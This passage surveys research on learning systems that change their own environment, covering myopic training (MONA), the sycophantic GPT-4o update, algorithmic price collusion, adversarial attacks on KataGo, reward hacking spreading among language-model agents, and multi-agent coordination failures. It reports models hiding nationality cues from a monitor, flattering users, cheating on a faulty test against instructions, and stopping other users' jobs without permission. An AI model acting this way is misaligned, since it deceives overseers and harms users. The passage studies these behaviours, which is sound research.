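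In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but trivial tests, which earned high rewards but led to bad code. With MONA, it earned less reward during training but wrote better code, as measured by tests it hadn't written. In another experiment, a model had to summarise loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decide on them from the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. Ordinary training taught the model to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary, which a monitor failed to notice. With MONA, it didn't hint at nationality, and it performed about as well as possible without knowing it.

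MONA removes the reward for plans that need several steps, but it still rewards a single flattering reply that wins immediate approval. Farquhar and colleagues say their method can't solve sycophancy. Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour emerged in conversations of one or two turns, and training over as many as ten turns did not make it significantly worse, perhaps because that training was unstable. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the short-sighted recommender pushed users' preferences in the same direction as the long-horizon one, but less far.

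A short horizon can even create a problem. In Carroll and colleagues' 2024 analysis, a system that looks one step ahead always chooses clickbait, which earns a click today but loses readers' trust later. A system that looks further ahead avoids it. Short-sighted training also misses good strategies that the overseer can't foresee. The Go program AlphaGo won a game in 2016 with the help of a move that experts first took for a blunder, and an overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for current systems, where they consider monitoring a better first step.

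### How selection can bring the incentive back

The protection also depends on keeping later outcomes out of every part of the training process. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers replaced the overseer's opinion with the result of letting a fixed copy of the model finish the task. The model went back to hinting at nationality, even though its training was still short-sighted. In tests by Krueger and colleagues, population-based training had a similar effect because it chose among short-sighted learners using results that their earlier actions had improved.

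Companies run an outer loop of this kind when they build several versions of a product, try them on users and keep the most successful. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards, which probably weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. The new model generally did well in tests on fixed datasets, but none of the company's release checks tested for sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model.

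In the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe how OpenAI chose that version. Engineers created many candidates and gave some users the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. Four employees said users preferred one candidate's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone objected that it was too eager to flatter and to prolong conversations, but OpenAI released it.

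Whether someone returns tomorrow depends on many replies, so choosing a model by its return rate can favour a model for its long-term effects on users, even if training scored each reply separately. The case doesn't prove that the chosen model changed its users, who may have liked flattery from the start. The selection was also much weaker than in the experiments, because it compared only a handful of candidates, while the experiments used hundreds of learners and many rounds. Training on the ratings may have contributed more than the final choice.

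A trial can also reward a model for changing what people ask of it. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that a chatbot can raise its average score by suggesting easy follow-up tasks or discouraging difficult ones. If the chatbot succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, reducing the share of hard tasks from 40% to 20% raises its average from 74% to 82%. As on the news site that lost its curious readers, the score rises even though the model has not improved.

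## Other learning agents as part of the environment

Unlike most chatbot users, rival firms, traders and opponents in a game often try to profit from a system's weaknesses, and many of them use learning systems of their own. Each of these systems is part of the others' environment, so whenever one learns, the others' environment changes.

### One agent's dynamics contain the others' policies

Researchers describe several agents in one environment as a *Markov game*. It works like a Markov decision process, except that the next state and each agent's reward depend on everyone's actions. Suppose the first agent takes action a in state s while the others take actions b. Let T(s′ | s, a, b) be the probability that the next state is s′, and let π₋₁(b | s) be the probability that the others choose b. The first agent then experiences the average

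P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π₋₁(b | s) T(s′ | s, a, b).

An agent's rewards, like its transition probabilities P, are averages over what the other agents do. P can change while the rules of the game, T, stay fixed, because P also depends on the other agents' policies. For example, suppose two robots share a doorway, and one can get through only if the other waits. If the other robot waits 90% of the time, entering works 90% of the time. If that robot learns to wait only 40% of the time, entering works 40% of the time, although the doorway is the same.

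This is called *non-stationarity*. As Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, point out, an agent's expected return can change even if its own policy and the game do not, which invalidates the convergence guarantees of standard single-agent learning. While the others' policies stay fixed, the agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process. (If the others react to past moves, the state has to include those moves.)

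When agents learn together, their cooperation can break down before anyone deploys a policy. In the stag hunt game, two hunters each choose between stag and hare. Suppose a hunter gets 3 for hare whatever the partner does, 4 for stag if both hunt it, and 0 for hunting stag alone. Stag is worth choosing only if the partner hunts it at least 75% of the time. If a partner who has been hunting stag 80% of the time experiments a little more, that rate can fall to 70%. The first hunter then switches to hare, which gives the partner a reason to switch too, and both end up with 3 instead of 4.

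Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026) analyse this collapse in *The Price of Paranoia*. They find that making the agents averse to risky rewards makes the collapse more likely, because hare is the safe choice. They propose instead that an agent update more cautiously when its partner is unpredictable.

Other agents can also adapt after training, and stabilising training doesn't prevent this. For example, a developer may train a policy against rivals that never change, see it converge smoothly, and then deploy it against rivals that study it and respond.

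### Two firms and one market

A two-firm example shows what such a response can cost. Two firms sell the same product at no cost to themselves. If they produce q₁ and q₂ units, the price is 120 − q₁ − q₂, so the first firm's profit is

q₁(120 − q₁ − q₂).

For any given q₂, the first firm's profit is highest at q₁ = (120 − q₂)/2. In the firm's logs, the rival produces 30 units, so the trained policy produces 45, for a predicted profit of 45 × 45 = 2,025. The rival then adapts in the same way and raises its output to (120 − 45)/2 = 37.5. The price falls to 37.5 and the first firm earns 1,687.50.

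After retraining on the new data, the first firm cuts its output to 41.25 units, and the rival raises its own to about 39.4. Each further round leaves the first firm's output a quarter as far from 40 units as before. When both firms produce 40 units, neither can gain by changing its output alone, a situation called a *Nash equilibrium*, and each earns 1,600.

The first firm would do better to commit to 60 units. The rival's best response is then 30 units, the price is 30, and the first firm earns 1,800. Economists call this a *Stackelberg* outcome, in which a leader moves first, knowing how the follower will respond.

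| Outcome | First firm's output | Rival's output | Price | First firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen forecast | 45 | 30 | 45 | 2,025 |
| Realised after the rival adapts | 45 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 1,687.50 |
| Performatively stable (Nash) | 40 | 40 | 40 | 1,600 |
| Performatively optimal (Stackelberg) | 60 | 30 | 30 | 1,800 |

The optimal policy isn't stable under retraining, because its logs record a rival producing 30 units, to which the best response is 45. The original logs may have come from this policy. If the rival was already responding optimally when it produced 30, the first firm must have been producing 60, the optimal amount. Training on those logs would then have replaced the best available policy with one that earned less once the rival first responded, and still less after retraining.

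The Stackelberg profit depends on the rival treating the 60 units as settled. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) argues that deploying an algorithm is a form of commitment that can raise prices even without threats. But the rival can deploy an algorithm too, and if both firms commit to 60 units, the price is zero and neither earns anything. The policy in the table is therefore optimal only against a rival that chooses its output in response to the 60 units.

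The firms could also restrict output together. If they produced 30 units each, the price would be 60 and each firm would earn 1,800. Either firm could then raise its profit to 2,025 by switching to 45 units, as long as the other didn't react. A cartel normally prevents this by threatening to punish any member that cheats, for example with a price war.

### Learners that settle on high prices

In simulations, learning agents often reach prices well above the Nash equilibrium level without communicating. Researchers disagree about whether the agents have learned to punish undercutting or have just failed to discover that undercutting is profitable.

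In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) repeated an influential 2020 experiment by Emilio Calvano and colleagues, training 1,024 pairs of Q-learning agents to set prices against each other. Each agent chose from 15 prices and knew only the prices the two agents had set in the previous period. The average price was 0.67 on a scale where 0 is the Nash price and 1 is the price a monopolist would charge.

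The agents appeared to punish price cuts. When the researchers forced one agent to undercut its partner for a single period, the partner almost always lowered its price, and in 98% of pairs both prices then returned to their earlier pattern. The forced cut lost money in 92% of pairs. In the original experiment, Calvano and colleagues had interpreted the same behavior as a learned scheme of reward and punishment.

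But the partner also cut its price when the researchers forced an agent to *raise* its price, a move towards the monopoly price that a cartel would have no reason to punish. In about nine pairs out of ten, every starting point led to the same long-run pattern, so prices would have returned to it after any disturbance. The agents also failed to recognise a real threat. When they were paired with a scripted rival that kept its price high until it was undercut and then dropped to the Nash price permanently, 77% of them undercut it within four periods.

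The researchers then calculated the best possible response to each frozen partner, which raised profit by 17.5% on average. A single undercut followed by a return to the old policy didn't usually raise profit, but a longer plan that allowed for the partner's reactions did. The agents had stopped experimenting before they found such a plan. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) gives a theoretical account of this lock-in, in which high prices can become permanent once Q-learning firms stop experimenting.

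The coordination also depended on which agents were paired. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched frozen agents from different training runs, the price index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, because each agent's policy suited the environment its own partner had created. In earlier work by Calvano and colleagues, re-matched agents kept learning, and their extra profits fell sharply but then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods. Changing partners would therefore lower prices among frozen agents, but perhaps only temporarily among agents that keep learning.

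### When agents do punish

Whether an agent learns to punish a rival's price cuts can depend on the opponent it trains against. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small language models to set prices. Models trained against copies of themselves learned a fixed markup near the Nash level and ignored their rival's price. Models trained against a rival that copied their last price learned to keep prices high. Models trained against a rival that often undercut them learned to match its cuts.

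The researchers then paired the models from the last two groups with copies of themselves. Typical pairs of both kinds charged about twice their cost and earned about 1.5 times the Nash profit, so their prices didn't show any difference between them. To find one, the researchers cloned the running market and forced one model in the clone to cut its price by 10%. In the pair trained against the copying rival, the partner didn't react, so the cut was profitable. In the other pair, the partner matched the cut in full, and the model that cut its price lost money.

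Enforcement of this kind appeared in only four of nine training runs against the undercutting rival, and even then price cuts of up to 5% were still profitable. None of the language models learned unaided to start the price war that would have deterred that rival, because they almost never tried it.

Trading agents have also behaved in ways that look like punishment. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (Koulouris and Campajola, 2026) describes an experiment in which two agents each had to sell 100 units of the same asset in ten steps, and every sale lowered the price for both. In all ten trained pairs, both agents' costs were below the Nash benchmark because they sold less at the start than Nash traders would.

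The researchers then forced one agent to make the opening trade of a schedule that would have paid off against an unresponsive partner. The partner sold faster over the next four steps, which pushed the price down while the first agent still had units to sell. In all 10,000 paired tests, the first agent lost more from this than it had gained. The partner could have earned more with a milder response.

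This is stronger evidence of deterrence than high profits alone, but it covers only one opening move. As the pricing agents showed, a single deviation can lose money even when a longer plan makes money. The simulated market also had almost no random price movement, so the partner's sales were easy to infer from the price.

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) report that noise changes how simulated Q-learning traders reach high profits. When there was little noise and prices were not very efficient, the traders learned to trade aggressively after a suspicious price move, which punished whoever had caused it. With more noise, they did not learn to punish each other but still earned more than traders should under competition.

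Early bad luck can make an agent abandon an aggressive strategy for good, just as it kept the website item from being tried again. If all the informed traders become too cautious in this way, they compete less and earn more, mainly at the expense of people who trade for reasons unrelated to the asset's value. Dou and colleagues call this route "artificial stupidity" and the first one "artificial intelligence". Tran and Yu saw artificial stupidity in their own Q-learning traders, which earned profits well above the Nash level although none of them reacted to a deviation.

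### Whether this would happen in real markets

The simulated firms need a lot of practice. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026), pricing agents that can choose any price, rather than one from a short list, can reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 periods. In 36% of the simulations, punishment made one-period deviations unprofitable. Completing 50,000 periods would take about five weeks if a shop changed its prices every minute, but almost six years if it changed them hourly. Firms could train their agents in a simulator first, but the agents would then face unfamiliar competitors in the real market, and the re-matching results suggest that most of the coordination would disappear.

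*Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) makes a similar objection, citing a study in which collusion broke down when agents moved from their training environment to the market. It also finds little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices, although most of the experiments use it. The experiments simplify in other ways too. Dou and colleagues gave all their traders the same algorithm with the same settings, and describe their work as a proof of concept. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that the price index fell from 0.64 to 0.23 when agents had 200 prices to choose from instead of 15, with the same amount of training.

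Some of the dispute is about the word "collusion". Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that colluding means making a secret agreement, whereas Dou and colleagues themselves say their traders have no agreement, communication or intent. The objection matters legally because competition law generally requires an agreement, but it doesn't affect the finding that the simulated traders earned more and other investors lost more.

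Real markets provide some evidence that the interaction matters. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations which found that, where two firms competed, margins rose after both adopted pricing software but not when only one did. This is hard to explain if the software just helped each station set better prices on its own. However, margins alone can't show whether the programs punished price cuts or had merely stopped trying them, since Tran and Yu's two pairs had nearly identical prices for different reasons.

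### Exploitability

High prices survive in these simulations partly because neither agent looks for the best response to the other. A more determined opponent would. *Exploitability* measures how much a policy can lose to an opponent that knows it and plays the best response. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the exploitability of a policy π is

v − min_σ u(π, σ),

where u(π, σ) is its average score against an opponent's policy σ, and v is the highest score that any policy can guarantee.

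In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, the value of the game, v, is 0. A policy trained against someone who always plays rock learns to always play paper, and scores 1 against that opponent. An opponent who adapts will play scissors, which lowers the policy's score to −1. Its exploitability, the amount by which its worst-case average score falls below v, is therefore 1. A policy that plays each move with equal probability has an exploitability of 0 but only breaks even on average against the rock player. A policy that plays paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each averages 0.25 against the rock player and has an exploitability of 0.25.

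An agent can score well on average against its training opponents and still be highly exploitable, because exploitability depends on its lowest score against any possible opponent, including those absent from training.

The Go program KataGo learned by playing against itself and became stronger than the best human players. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues froze KataGo and trained an adversary that won more than 97% of games against it at superhuman settings. The adversary was poor at Go in general, and human amateurs could beat it. It won by leading KataGo into positions that the program badly misjudged, often involving a large group of stones arranged in a ring. Human experts learned to use the same trick.

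In 2024, researchers including members of the same group tested three defences for Go programs: training them on hand-made examples of the weakness, training them repeatedly against new adversaries, and changing the design of the neural network. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three. As in repeated retraining, each defence had been fitted to the previous opponent, and deploying it gave the next one something new to adapt to.

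Measuring an agent's exploitability exactly requires finding the best possible opponent against it. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso could calculate the best response to each pricing agent because its environment had only 225 states. In Go, a trained adversary gives only a lower bound on how much a program can lose, so a failed attack doesn't prove that the program is safe.

### How one cheat spreads among language-model agents

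Language-model agents can change one another's behaviour without further training, because they read each other's messages and work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions prohibited writing code just to pass that test, and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. Most experiments used the model GPT-5.6 Luna.

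When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submitted code, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Both groups used the same model and had the same rule against cheating.

Cheating could also start without an example. In the first round of the team experiment, when the record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team's instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When given that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that weren't given it.

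An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. One likely reason is that the rejected code still showed how to pass the faulty test. After a teammate posted a warning about the test, 20% of agents cheated when the record showed no verdict on the earlier cheat, compared with 82% when it showed the cheat as accepted.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. The share of other agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. But when the agents moved on to a second problem, none of them cheated. In a separate experiment, cheating did carry over to a new problem within the same conversation, but much less when a new agent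 took over with only the first agent's notes.

The effect depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, so the results don't show how often cheating starts to spread in ordinary use.

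Testing a single agent can greatly underestimate how often agents cheat in a team. Suppose each of 16 agents has an independent 4% chance of cheating before seeing the others' work. The chance that at least one cheats is 1 − 0.96¹⁶, or about 48%. If an automatic check accepts the cheat and all the agents see it, 94% of them may cheat in the next round. Averaged over all teams, including those where nobody cheated at first, the expected rate in that round is about 47%, nearly twelve times the rate measured in isolation. Vaid recommends that developers test agents while they can see other agents' graded work.

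### Agents that serve different people

A group can also fail when nobody cheats and each agent could handle its own task. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator serving all the users with teams in which each user had their own agent. It tested up to five models in 77 scenarios across four settings, where users shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for merging code.

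Teams did worse than a coordinator in all four settings. With a shared computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for a coordinator using the same model. Teams that couldn't communicate achieved 7%. Many agents never acted, especially in larger teams. For Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

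In the group orders and bookings, one user made a specific request, such as asking for only a side dish. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request beforehand, but the message had reached its working context by then in only 47–67% of cases. When the researchers reran failed cases and blocked the checkout until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 teams honoured the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% in a rerun without the block.

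Separate agents don't have to do worse than a single coordinator. In the clinic, agents often offered urgent patients an alternative instead of moving a routine appointment. Clearer instructions about booking and about using information from other callers raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. But the coordinator didn't receive those instructions, so this doesn't prove that teams are better. The original comparison has a similar limit, because the coordinator had both every user's request in one place and sole responsibility for the result.

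A test with one user and one agent would reveal none of these failures, because the agent would have no peers to miss messages from or leave work to. Testing the whole team can also mislead a developer who looks only at the total result. GPT and Qwen agents sharing a computing budget stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it.

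## Training methods that take the environment's response into account

Methods that aim for the performatively optimal model need some information about how the world would respond to models other than the one in use. A designer may know the general form of the response, or may be able to deploy several models and compare the results. A designer with only historical records has to guess a range of plausible responses. If other learners are present, it also helps to know how they learn.

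### The gradient term that ordinary training drops

Let R(θ, θ′) be the average loss of model θ on the data that model θ′ induces, so that PR(θ) = R(θ, θ). A small change h in the model changes the performative risk by

[R(θ + h, θ) − R(θ, θ)] + [R(θ + h, θ + h) − R(θ + h, θ)].

The first bracket is the change in loss on the current data, and the second is the further change caused by the data's response. If we divide by h and let h go to zero, the slope, or gradient, of the performative risk splits into a *direct term* and a *response term*. Ordinary training follows only the direct term.

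For the bus company that retraining drove to zero service, the two terms have opposite signs. The loss at service level θ is θ²/2 − θz, where z = 0.8θ is the number of passengers per bus. The direct term is θ − z = 0.2θ, so cutting service seems to reduce the loss. But each extra unit of service brings 0.8 more passengers per bus, which makes the response term −0.8θ. The full slope is their sum, −0.6θ, so the company should expand service.

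With real data, the designer usually knows the loss but not how the data respond. If p(z; θ) is the probability density of the data under model θ, then

response term = E[ℓ(z; θ) ∇ log p(z; θ)].

This follows from differentiating p inside the average and using ∇p = p ∇ log p. The formula gives positive weight to outcomes that become more likely as θ rises and negative weight to those that become less likely. The methods below differ mainly in how they estimate this term.

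### Fitting a model of the response

*Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling* (Du, Xie and Dong, 2026) describes several methods that fit a response model. In the two-stage method of Miller and colleagues, the designer deploys random models, fits a straight line to the resulting shifts in the data, and then optimises as if that line were correct. A bus company that tried service levels of 4 and 6 would see 3.2 and 4.8 passengers per bus, infer a slope of 0.8, and correctly choose full service. Plug-in optimisation, which Licong Lin and Tijana Zrnic proposed in 2023, works the same way but allows response models other than straight lines.

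A wrong family can lead to a bad decision. Suppose no bus attracts more than 5 passengers. The trials at 4 and 6 would look the same, so the company would still predict a profit of 30 at full service. It would actually earn 10 × 5 − 50 = 0, compared with about 11.7 at the best level, 6.25. More data from the same two trials would not reveal the mistake.

Performative gradient descent, which Zachary Izzo and colleagues introduced in 2021, updates its estimate of the environment's response during training. The designer specifies a family of distributions for the data, such as bell curves with an unknown mean. After a few rounds of ordinary updates, the method compares recent models with the data they induced to estimate how the mean changes with the model. This requires no extra deployments, but it can estimate the response only in directions the model has already moved. If the direct term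 of the gradient is zero at the start, the model never moves, so the method cannot estimate the response.

Hamaguchi, Hikima and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems*, avoid this by deliberately deploying nearby models. Their method raises and lowers each of the n parameters slightly, which takes 2n + 1 deployments per update. A shop with 20 products would have to try 41 price lists to change its prices once. It would estimate average sales of every product under each list, and so learn how each price affects each product's sales. A variant updates the estimate for one parameter at a time and needs only one or three deployments per update after the first, but the researchers did not prove that it converges.

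The methods were compared on four synthetic problems. When the data shifted linearly, as the plug-in method assumes, that method was fastest. In a problem whose direct term was zero at the starting point, ordinary retraining and performative gradient descent barely moved. The plug-in method improved but then stalled because its linear model was wrong, while the adaptive method came close to the best solution. The adaptive method also came close to the best solution quickly in the other two problems, one of which involved setting prices.

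The adaptive method still requires the designer to know the family of distributions, for example that daily sales follow the Poisson distribution often used for counts. Hamaguchi and colleagues also warn that when the environment's real response is small, noise can hide the differences between nearby deployments.

### Measuring the response without modelling it

Du and colleagues estimate the performative risk close to the current model without using the family of distributions. Their method first uses the known loss to calculate how nearby models would perform on the current data. It then deploys one slightly altered model for each of the n parameters and measures how the current model's loss changes on the data these models induce. The estimate combines both results.

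The method uses this estimate only for models close to the current one, a set called the *trust region*. It chooses the model in that region with the lowest estimated risk, deploys it, and compares the actual improvement with the predicted one. If the actual improvement is large enough, the method keeps the new model and may widen the region. Otherwise it returns to the old model and narrows the region.

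In the example of the bus company whose buses never attract more than 5 passengers, small trials at a service level of 6 suggest that raising service to 7 would add 3.1 to profit. The trial at 7 instead lowers profit by 0.3, so the company goes back to 6, halves its step and tries 6.5. The predicted gain is now 1.7 and the actual gain is about 0.6, roughly a third of the prediction. The company keeps the change because the researchers' main tests required only a fifth of the predicted gain. The method has no more information about passengers than the two-stage method had, but it checks each step before going further.

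The researchers tested it on two real datasets, one on credit and one on income, with simulated responses from the people in them. All the methods had the same total number of samples. When everyone responded in the same linear way, performative gradient descent and the two-stage method got closer to a zero gradient than the trust-region method did. When two groups responded in opposite directions, the trust-region method got closest on both datasets, and the two-stage method ended with a larger gradient than it started with. In another test, which mixed two types of response in varying proportions, the adaptive method was fairly stable but needed more samples than the trust-region method.

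These tests favour methods that measure the response well, because nearly all of the gradient came from the response term. The tests also measure the gradient rather than the loss, and a zero gradient doesn't guarantee a good model. For example, the bus company's gradient is zero when it runs no service, which is its worst policy.

The convergence proof assumes a smooth loss and a smooth response, and shows only that the method will probably find a point where the gradient is below a chosen tolerance. Halving the tolerance multiplies the bound on the total number of samples by 64. Each update takes two more deployments than the model has parameters, so a model with 1,000 parameters would need 1,002 deployments per update. The researchers also point out that the trial models may affect the people exposed to them even if the method later rejects them.

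Slow responses can also give the estimated slope the wrong sign. Suppose the original bus company measures passenger numbers when only 15% of the response to each trial has occurred. It would estimate the response term at −0.12θ instead of −0.8θ. Adding the direct term of 0.2θ gives a positive slope, so the company would cut service, just as it did when it ignored the response.

### Searching for the best policy

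*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* applies a similar idea to policies that act over many steps. The algorithm changes the policy slightly in a random direction, then by the same amount in the opposite direction, and measures the value of each altered policy in the environment that results from it. The difference between the two values gives the slope in that direction, and averaging over many directions gives an estimate of the gradient. In each state, the algorithm then shifts some probability towards the action with the highest estimated gradient, while keeping every action's probability above a minimum.

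The objective includes an *entropy bonus*, which rewards the policy for spreading its choices over several actions. If the bonus is strong enough compared with the environment's response, any policy where the objective's gradient is zero is optimal for this objective. The proof also requires that rewards and transitions change smoothly with the policy and that every policy visits every state often enough. Under these conditions, the algorithm can get as close as desired to the performatively optimal policy, but halving the tolerance takes about 16 times as many policy evaluations.

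The only test used an artificial environment with five states and four actions, where the reward for an action equals the probability that the policy takes it. Repeated retraining started from a policy that chooses at random and never moved away from it, because every action then gives the same reward of ¼. A policy that always took the same action in each state would get a reward of 1 per step. The new algorithm moved away from random choice and got more reward, both with and without the bonus in the score.

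However, the proof doesn't cover this test. The paper's formula requires a bonus strength of at least 20,000, and the test used 0.5. At 20,000, the bonus would be far larger than the rewards, and the optimal policy would be almost random. The test suggests that the algorithm can work well even when the proof's conditions aren't met, but the test also used about 802,000 policy evaluations. A computer could calculate these because the environment was known. In a hospital or a market, each evaluation would require deploying a policy for long enough to measure its value.

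### Training on history against a range of environments

A designer who can't experiment can train a policy to do well in the worst of several plausible environments. This is called *robust reinforcement learning*. The designer chooses an *uncertainty set* U around the recorded environment and looks for the policy with the highest value of

min V(π; M), over all environments M in U.

If the environment M(π) that results from deploying policy π belongs to the set U, the policy will earn at least its minimum return over U. The designer gets this guarantee before deployment, but has to choose U without seeing how the environment responds.

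Most uncertainty sets are symmetric, meaning they allow equal departures from the recorded data in every direction. Ma and Huang (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Finance*, argue that this is wrong for trading, because a purchase tends to push the price up. Suppose the records give a 25% chance of a one-cent fall in price, a 50% chance of no change and a 25% chance of a one-cent rise. The designer thinks a purchase could move up to 12 percentage points of probability from a fall to a rise. A symmetric set that includes this shift must also include a 12-point shift from a rise to a fall. An agent that buys shares to hold them would then train against a market in which its own purchases make the price more likely to fall.

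Their *elliptic* set contains every point whose distances to two fixed points, the foci, add up to no more than a constant. In the example, the designer could place one focus at no shift and the other at an upward shift of 10 points, and limit the total distance to 14. The set would then run from a downward shift of 2 points to an upward shift of 12. For a sale, the designer would reverse the directions. Ma and Huang derive formulas for the worst environment in several such sets, so training needs only a correction to each ordinary value update.

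The agents trained on a year of price data without market impact and were then tested on the second half of 2022 with simulated impact. The table gives the Sharpe ratios (return relative to volatility). The momentum strategy is a fixed rule that buys assets whose prices have been rising.

| Asset | Momentum strategy | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Symmetric set | Elliptic set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
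| Meta shares | −0.95 | 1.74 | −0.28 | 2.48 |
| Microsoft shares | 1.10 | −1.75 | −0.82 | 1.20 |
| SPY, an S&P 500 fund | 1.69 | −1.64 | 0.17 | 1.60 |

The elliptic agent beat the other two learning agents on every asset. Ma and Huang describe its Sharpe ratio as consistently the highest, but the momentum strategy's was slightly higher on SPY. The test covered only three assets over six months, which is weak evidence, and the differences between agents reflect trading luck as well as how they handled impact.

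In a second experiment, Ma and Huang tested larger portfolios, up to about $200 million. They measured the gap between final portfolio values with and without impact, as a fraction of starting cash, and did not report Sharpe ratios. The gap grew sharply for the ordinary agent but stayed small for the elliptic one. The simulated impact covers only the cost of using up orders in the book, and Ma and Huang acknowledge that very large trades can also trigger buying or selling by other institutions. In their default settings, the foci depend on whether the agent is buying or selling but not on the size of the trade, even though real impact grows with size.

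Robust training can also make an agent too cautious. On Meta shares, the agent trained with the symmetric set lost about 3% in six months, while the ordinary agent gained 20%. Ma and Huang say that their smaller sets reduce this risk but can't eliminate it. In the earlier invented trade, a designer who guarded against twice the true impact would earn half the best possible profit, which is still much better than the loss from underestimating impact by half.

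### Learning alongside other learners

If another learner is part of the environment, an agent can try to predict that learner's next update and take it into account. In the two-firm market, suppose the rival adjusts its output q₂ by a step η in the direction that raises its own profit:

change in q₂ = η(120 − q₁ − 2q₂).

Each extra unit the first firm produces therefore makes the rival produce η fewer units after its update. This raises the price by η on all q₁ of the first firm's units. The slope of the first firm's profit becomes

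120 − 2q₁ − q₂ + ηq₁,

where the last term is the response term. Once the rival's output has settled, the first firm produces 60/(1.5 − η) units. If η is 0, this is the Nash output of 40. If η is 0.5, the rival reaches its best response in a single step, and the first firm produces the Stackelberg output of 60.

Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced this kind of update in 2018 as LOLA, short for "learning with opponent-learning awareness". In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two LOLA agents learned to cooperate by copying each other's last move, while ordinary learners mostly defected. But LOLA assumes that the opponent is an ordinary learner with known goals. If both firms in the example use the rule with η at 0.5, each expects the other to cut output, but neither does. Each produces 48 units and earns 1,152, less than the Nash profit of 1,600. In 2019 Alistair Letcher and colleagues showed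 that LOLA can settle at points that are not equilibria, and proposed a corrected version.

Another approach is to train against many different opponents, which doesn't require knowing how any of them learns. DeepMind's AlphaStar trained for the game StarCraft II in a league that included its own past versions and agents designed to find its weaknesses. In 2019 it ranked above 99.8% of human players. Variety also helped in a cooperative cooking game, where DJ Strouse and colleagues found in 2021 that agents trained with a varied population of partners worked better with people than agents trained with copies of themselves.

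The population has to include opponents that react, because adding more opponents with fixed behavior would not teach an agent how a real competitor responds. Suppose the first firm trains against rivals of which a third always produce 30 units, a third 40 and a third 50. Their average is 40, so the firm learns to produce 40. If half the rivals choose their best response to its output and the rest always produce 40, it learns to produce about 47. If all of them respond this way, it learns to produce 60.

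Training against a population of opponents, even ones that react to the agent, can't guarantee good results against opponents unlike any in that population, such as the new adversaries that beat the improved Go programs.

### The incentive to change people

The response term rewards any change in the data that lowers the loss, even if the change comes from influencing people or, as on the news site, driving some of them away. A method that follows the full gradient acts directly on this incentive, which stays hidden under ordinary gradient descent on current data.

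A system can also be meant to influence people. A routing app that aims for the best split of traffic has to move drivers from one road to the other. Whether the influence is acceptable depends partly on whether the loss measures something that matters to the people affected, such as travel time, or only how predictable they are. A designer who estimates the direct and response terms separately can see how much of a predicted improvement depends on changing people. The designer can then penalise unwanted changes, as Carroll and colleagues did for shifts in preferences, or give up that part of the improvement.

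| Method | Information needed | Deployments | Guarantee | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage and plug-in | Loss and form of the response | Enough varied models to fit the response | Near-optimal model if the form is right | A wrong form can lead to a bad model |
| Performative gradient descent | Loss and family of distributions | One per update | Near-zero gradient in a few simple cases | Learns nothing if the model doesn't move |
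| Adaptive gradient method | Loss and family of distributions | 2n + 1 per update | Near-zero gradient on average | Wrong family, or noise when the response is small |
| Trust region | Loss | n + 2 per update | Near-zero gradient with high probability | Many trials, and may stop at a poor model |
| Direct search for the optimal policy | Value of each policy tried | About 802,000 policy evaluations in the test | Near-optimal policy if the entropy bonus is strong enough | Too many trials, and the bonus can outweigh the rewards |
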